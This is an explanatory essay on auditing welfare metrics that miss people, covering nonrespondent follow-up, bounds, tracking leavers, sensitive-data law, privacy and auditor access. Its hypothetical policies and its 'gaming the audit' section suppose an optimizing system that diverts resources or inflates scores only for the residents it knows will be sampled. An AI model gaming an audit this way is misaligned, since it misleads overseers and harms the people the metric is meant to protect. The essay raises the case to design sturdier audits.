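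In January 2026, the Bureau repealed the rules that had governed such decisions since 2001. The rules applied to the detailed counts that states use to draw districts. Before choosing a method for those counts, the Commerce Secretary had to receive a report from a committee of 12 senior Bureau officials, along with any recommendation from the director. The Bureau had to publish both at the same time. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Bureau called the rules obsolete and objected that publication could inhibit frank advice and create "publicized conflict" within the department. The Census Project's *Rule Change on Releasing Decennial Census Population Information* also describes the language as outdated.

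The repeal neither requires nor forbids adjustment, and the Secretary can still ask for advice and publish it. But the public can no longer count on finding out when the Bureau's experts disagreed with the Secretary, and that disclosure was a safeguard against the tampering Mosbacher feared.

An auditor of a welfare metric can face the same choice, because evidence that the metric misses 100 people doesn't establish where they live or how they are doing. Adding a correction is even riskier when a system optimizes the metric, since the system would also optimize the correction's assumptions. In the example of 1,000 people, reweighting by district made policy A look like a gain for everyone. It is safer to publish the audit's estimate beside the unadjusted metric and decide in advance how large a discrepancy should stop the system from acting on the metric.

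### Following up people who did not answer

A count of missing people doesn't measure their welfare, so somebody has to reach at least some of them. In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed starting with a cheap survey, then choosing a random sample of the people who didn't reply and making an expensive effort to interview every one of them. If it succeeds,

estimated mean = (1 − m) × mean of respondents + m × mean of those followed up

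where m is the share who didn't reply at first. The method allows nonrespondents to differ from respondents in any way, because a random sample represents them directly.

Some people don't answer the second time either. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by making the worst-case assumption only about those who still don't answer. On a scale from 0 to 10, the range for the true mean is then 10 × m × (1 − r) points wide, where r is the share of the follow-up sample that answers.

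They tested the method in an experiment on how news stories about political division affect people's views of the two US parties. Of 1,980 participants, 536 did not return for a second survey ten days later. The researchers offered 100 of these, chosen at random, $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 replied. Without the follow-up, the effect could lie anywhere between −1.54 and +1.71 on a scale from 0 to 6. With it, the range was 72% narrower, from −0.34 to +0.57, but still didn't establish whether the effect was positive or negative.

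The method assumes that people give the same answers in both rounds. That assumption could fail if an interviewer in the room makes people less willing to admit they are unhappy, or if the payment cheers them up.

Under policy B, which moves the survey online, auditors could follow up with the 50 people who dropped out. Suppose they reach 40, whose mean score is still 2.6. Even if the other 10 all score a perfect 10, the mean for the original 900 people would be only about 6.08, so it can't have risen from 6.0 to 6.2 as reported.

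Policy A is harder to detect because the people in the shelter were never on the survey list, so they don't count as nonrespondents. Auditors would have to draw a random sample of places, including shelters and hostels, and visit them before and after the policy. If 90% of residents answered each time and had the same average as those who didn't answer, the auditors could place the residents' mean between 2.7 and 3.7 before the policy and between 0.9 and 1.9 after it, so they could be certain it had fallen by at least 0.8 points. They still couldn't tell whether the mean for all 1,000 people had risen or fallen, because the true change is only −0.02. An audit should therefore report the welfare of the people it finds separately, as well as including them in the average.

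### Leavers, bounds and outside signals

Auditors can often detect exit from records that the operator already has. They need the last score of everyone who left and the reason for leaving, such as death, a move, a refusal or removal by the operator. They can then split the reported change in two:

change in measured mean = change among those who stayed + effect of who left

For policy B, this gives 0 + 0.2, so the whole gain comes from people leaving. Auditors also need to check the recorded reasons for leaving, because an operator can label a removal as a refusal. Suppose 250 people have left a waiting list and the operator wrongly removed 50 of them. If auditors trace 20 of the 250 at random, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least one wrongful removal.

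Publishing the missing share and the worst-case range beside the headline figure takes almost no extra work. After policy B, the entry would read "6.2 among the 85% of people measured, and between 5.27 and 6.77 for everyone". The previous year's entry would have shown 90% measured and a narrower range, so a reader could see that the average had risen while the share of people measured had fallen. After policy A, the missing share is still 10% and both ends of the range rise, so this check does not detect diversion.

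Death records, emergency admissions and shelter use can reveal harm to people who never answer a survey. These signals are weak for small groups. If two of the shelter's 100 residents normally die each year, four or more deaths would occur by chance in about one year in seven. In a city with 10,000 such residents, a rise from 200 deaths to 400 would be far too large to explain by chance. Shelter use is more ambiguous, because a fall could mean people have found homes or the shelter has turned them away.

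The table applies the checks to both policies.

| Check | Policy A (diversion) | Policy B (exit) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the number measured with population records | Misses it | Detects it |
| Publishing the missing share and range | Misses it | Detects it |
| Tracking everyone who leaves | Misses it | Detects it |
| Following up a sample of nonrespondents | Misses it | Detects it |
| Visiting a random sample of places, including shelters | Detects it | Detects it if it reaches the people who left |
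| Monitoring deaths and clinic visits | May detect it if the group is large | Misses it, since nobody's life changes |

Most of these checks detect only people leaving the data, so an operator could pass several of them while diverting resources from people who were never in it.

### Group labels and the law

The counting example showed why auditors want to know which group people belong to, but many organizations don't record ethnicity, disability or migration status. Some analysts guess ethnicity from names and addresses. Suppose 90% of one group and 60% of an equally large group answer a survey, and the guesses are right for 80% of each. The apparent response rates are then 84% and 66%, so the gap looks like 18 points instead of 30. Follow-up with a random sample of nonrespondents avoids this problem because the sample represents all of them without classifying them, although a small sample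 may contain few members of any one group.

European Union law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems used to decide who qualifies for public benefits. They may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must control access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, extended the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI systems they did not develop.

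This lets an operator check for bias but doesn't oblige people to reveal their ethnicity, and it creates no data about people who have no record. The ban on sharing could also prevent an outside auditor from seeing the data. The most useful labels for finding people missing from the data may be less sensitive ones, such as whether someone rents, lives in a hostel or owns a phone. The special restrictions generally don't cover these, though ordinary data-protection law does.

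### Privacy, cost and gaming the audit

Dual-system estimation requires names or other identifiers to match people between lists, so auditors can't use it where only anonymous interviews are safe. They can use those interviews to measure shelter residents' welfare, but not to find out whether the residents are also missing from another list.

Published tables can reveal identities too. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), Census Bureau tests showed that linking records from the 2010 census to commercial data could identify more than 52 million people. For 2020, the Bureau protected its detailed tables with differential privacy, which adds a calculated amount of random error. Critics say these errors make the data unusable. The Commerce Department has banned both this method and the older practice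 of swapping records between similar households. The Center warns that the Bureau may respond by publishing less detail on race and ethnicity, which outside auditors need to compare groups.

Follow-up is the main expense. If an online interview costs $5 and finding a nonrespondent in person costs $150, interviewing 900 people online costs $4,500 and finding 40 nonrespondents costs $6,000. An operator could therefore publish the missing share and track leavers every month, follow up a random sample every year, and send auditors to shelters and hostels before and after any large change in services. Population records can help auditors decide where to look first.

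A system can also game the audit. Suppose it has a list of the 40 residents, out of the shelter's 100, whom the auditors will interview, and it raises those 40 from 1 to 10 while leaving the other 60 at 1. The audit would report a mean of 10, but the true mean would be 4.6. Auditors can prevent this by choosing the sample at random after the system has acted and keeping the names from its operator. They should also keep the dates of visits secret, since a system with the schedule could time its help to the visits. Including the audit result in the system's objective would directly reward gaming the audit.

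Auditors also need a right of access that the operator can't withdraw. In 2026, the Census Bureau tested whether mail carriers could collect census answers in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026) reports that the Postal Service refused to let inspectors watch the carriers at work in June. The Bureau's own supervisors couldn't see the carriers' case notes or hours worked. In August, the Postal Service allowed two days of observation of a test that ran from June 1 to August 31.
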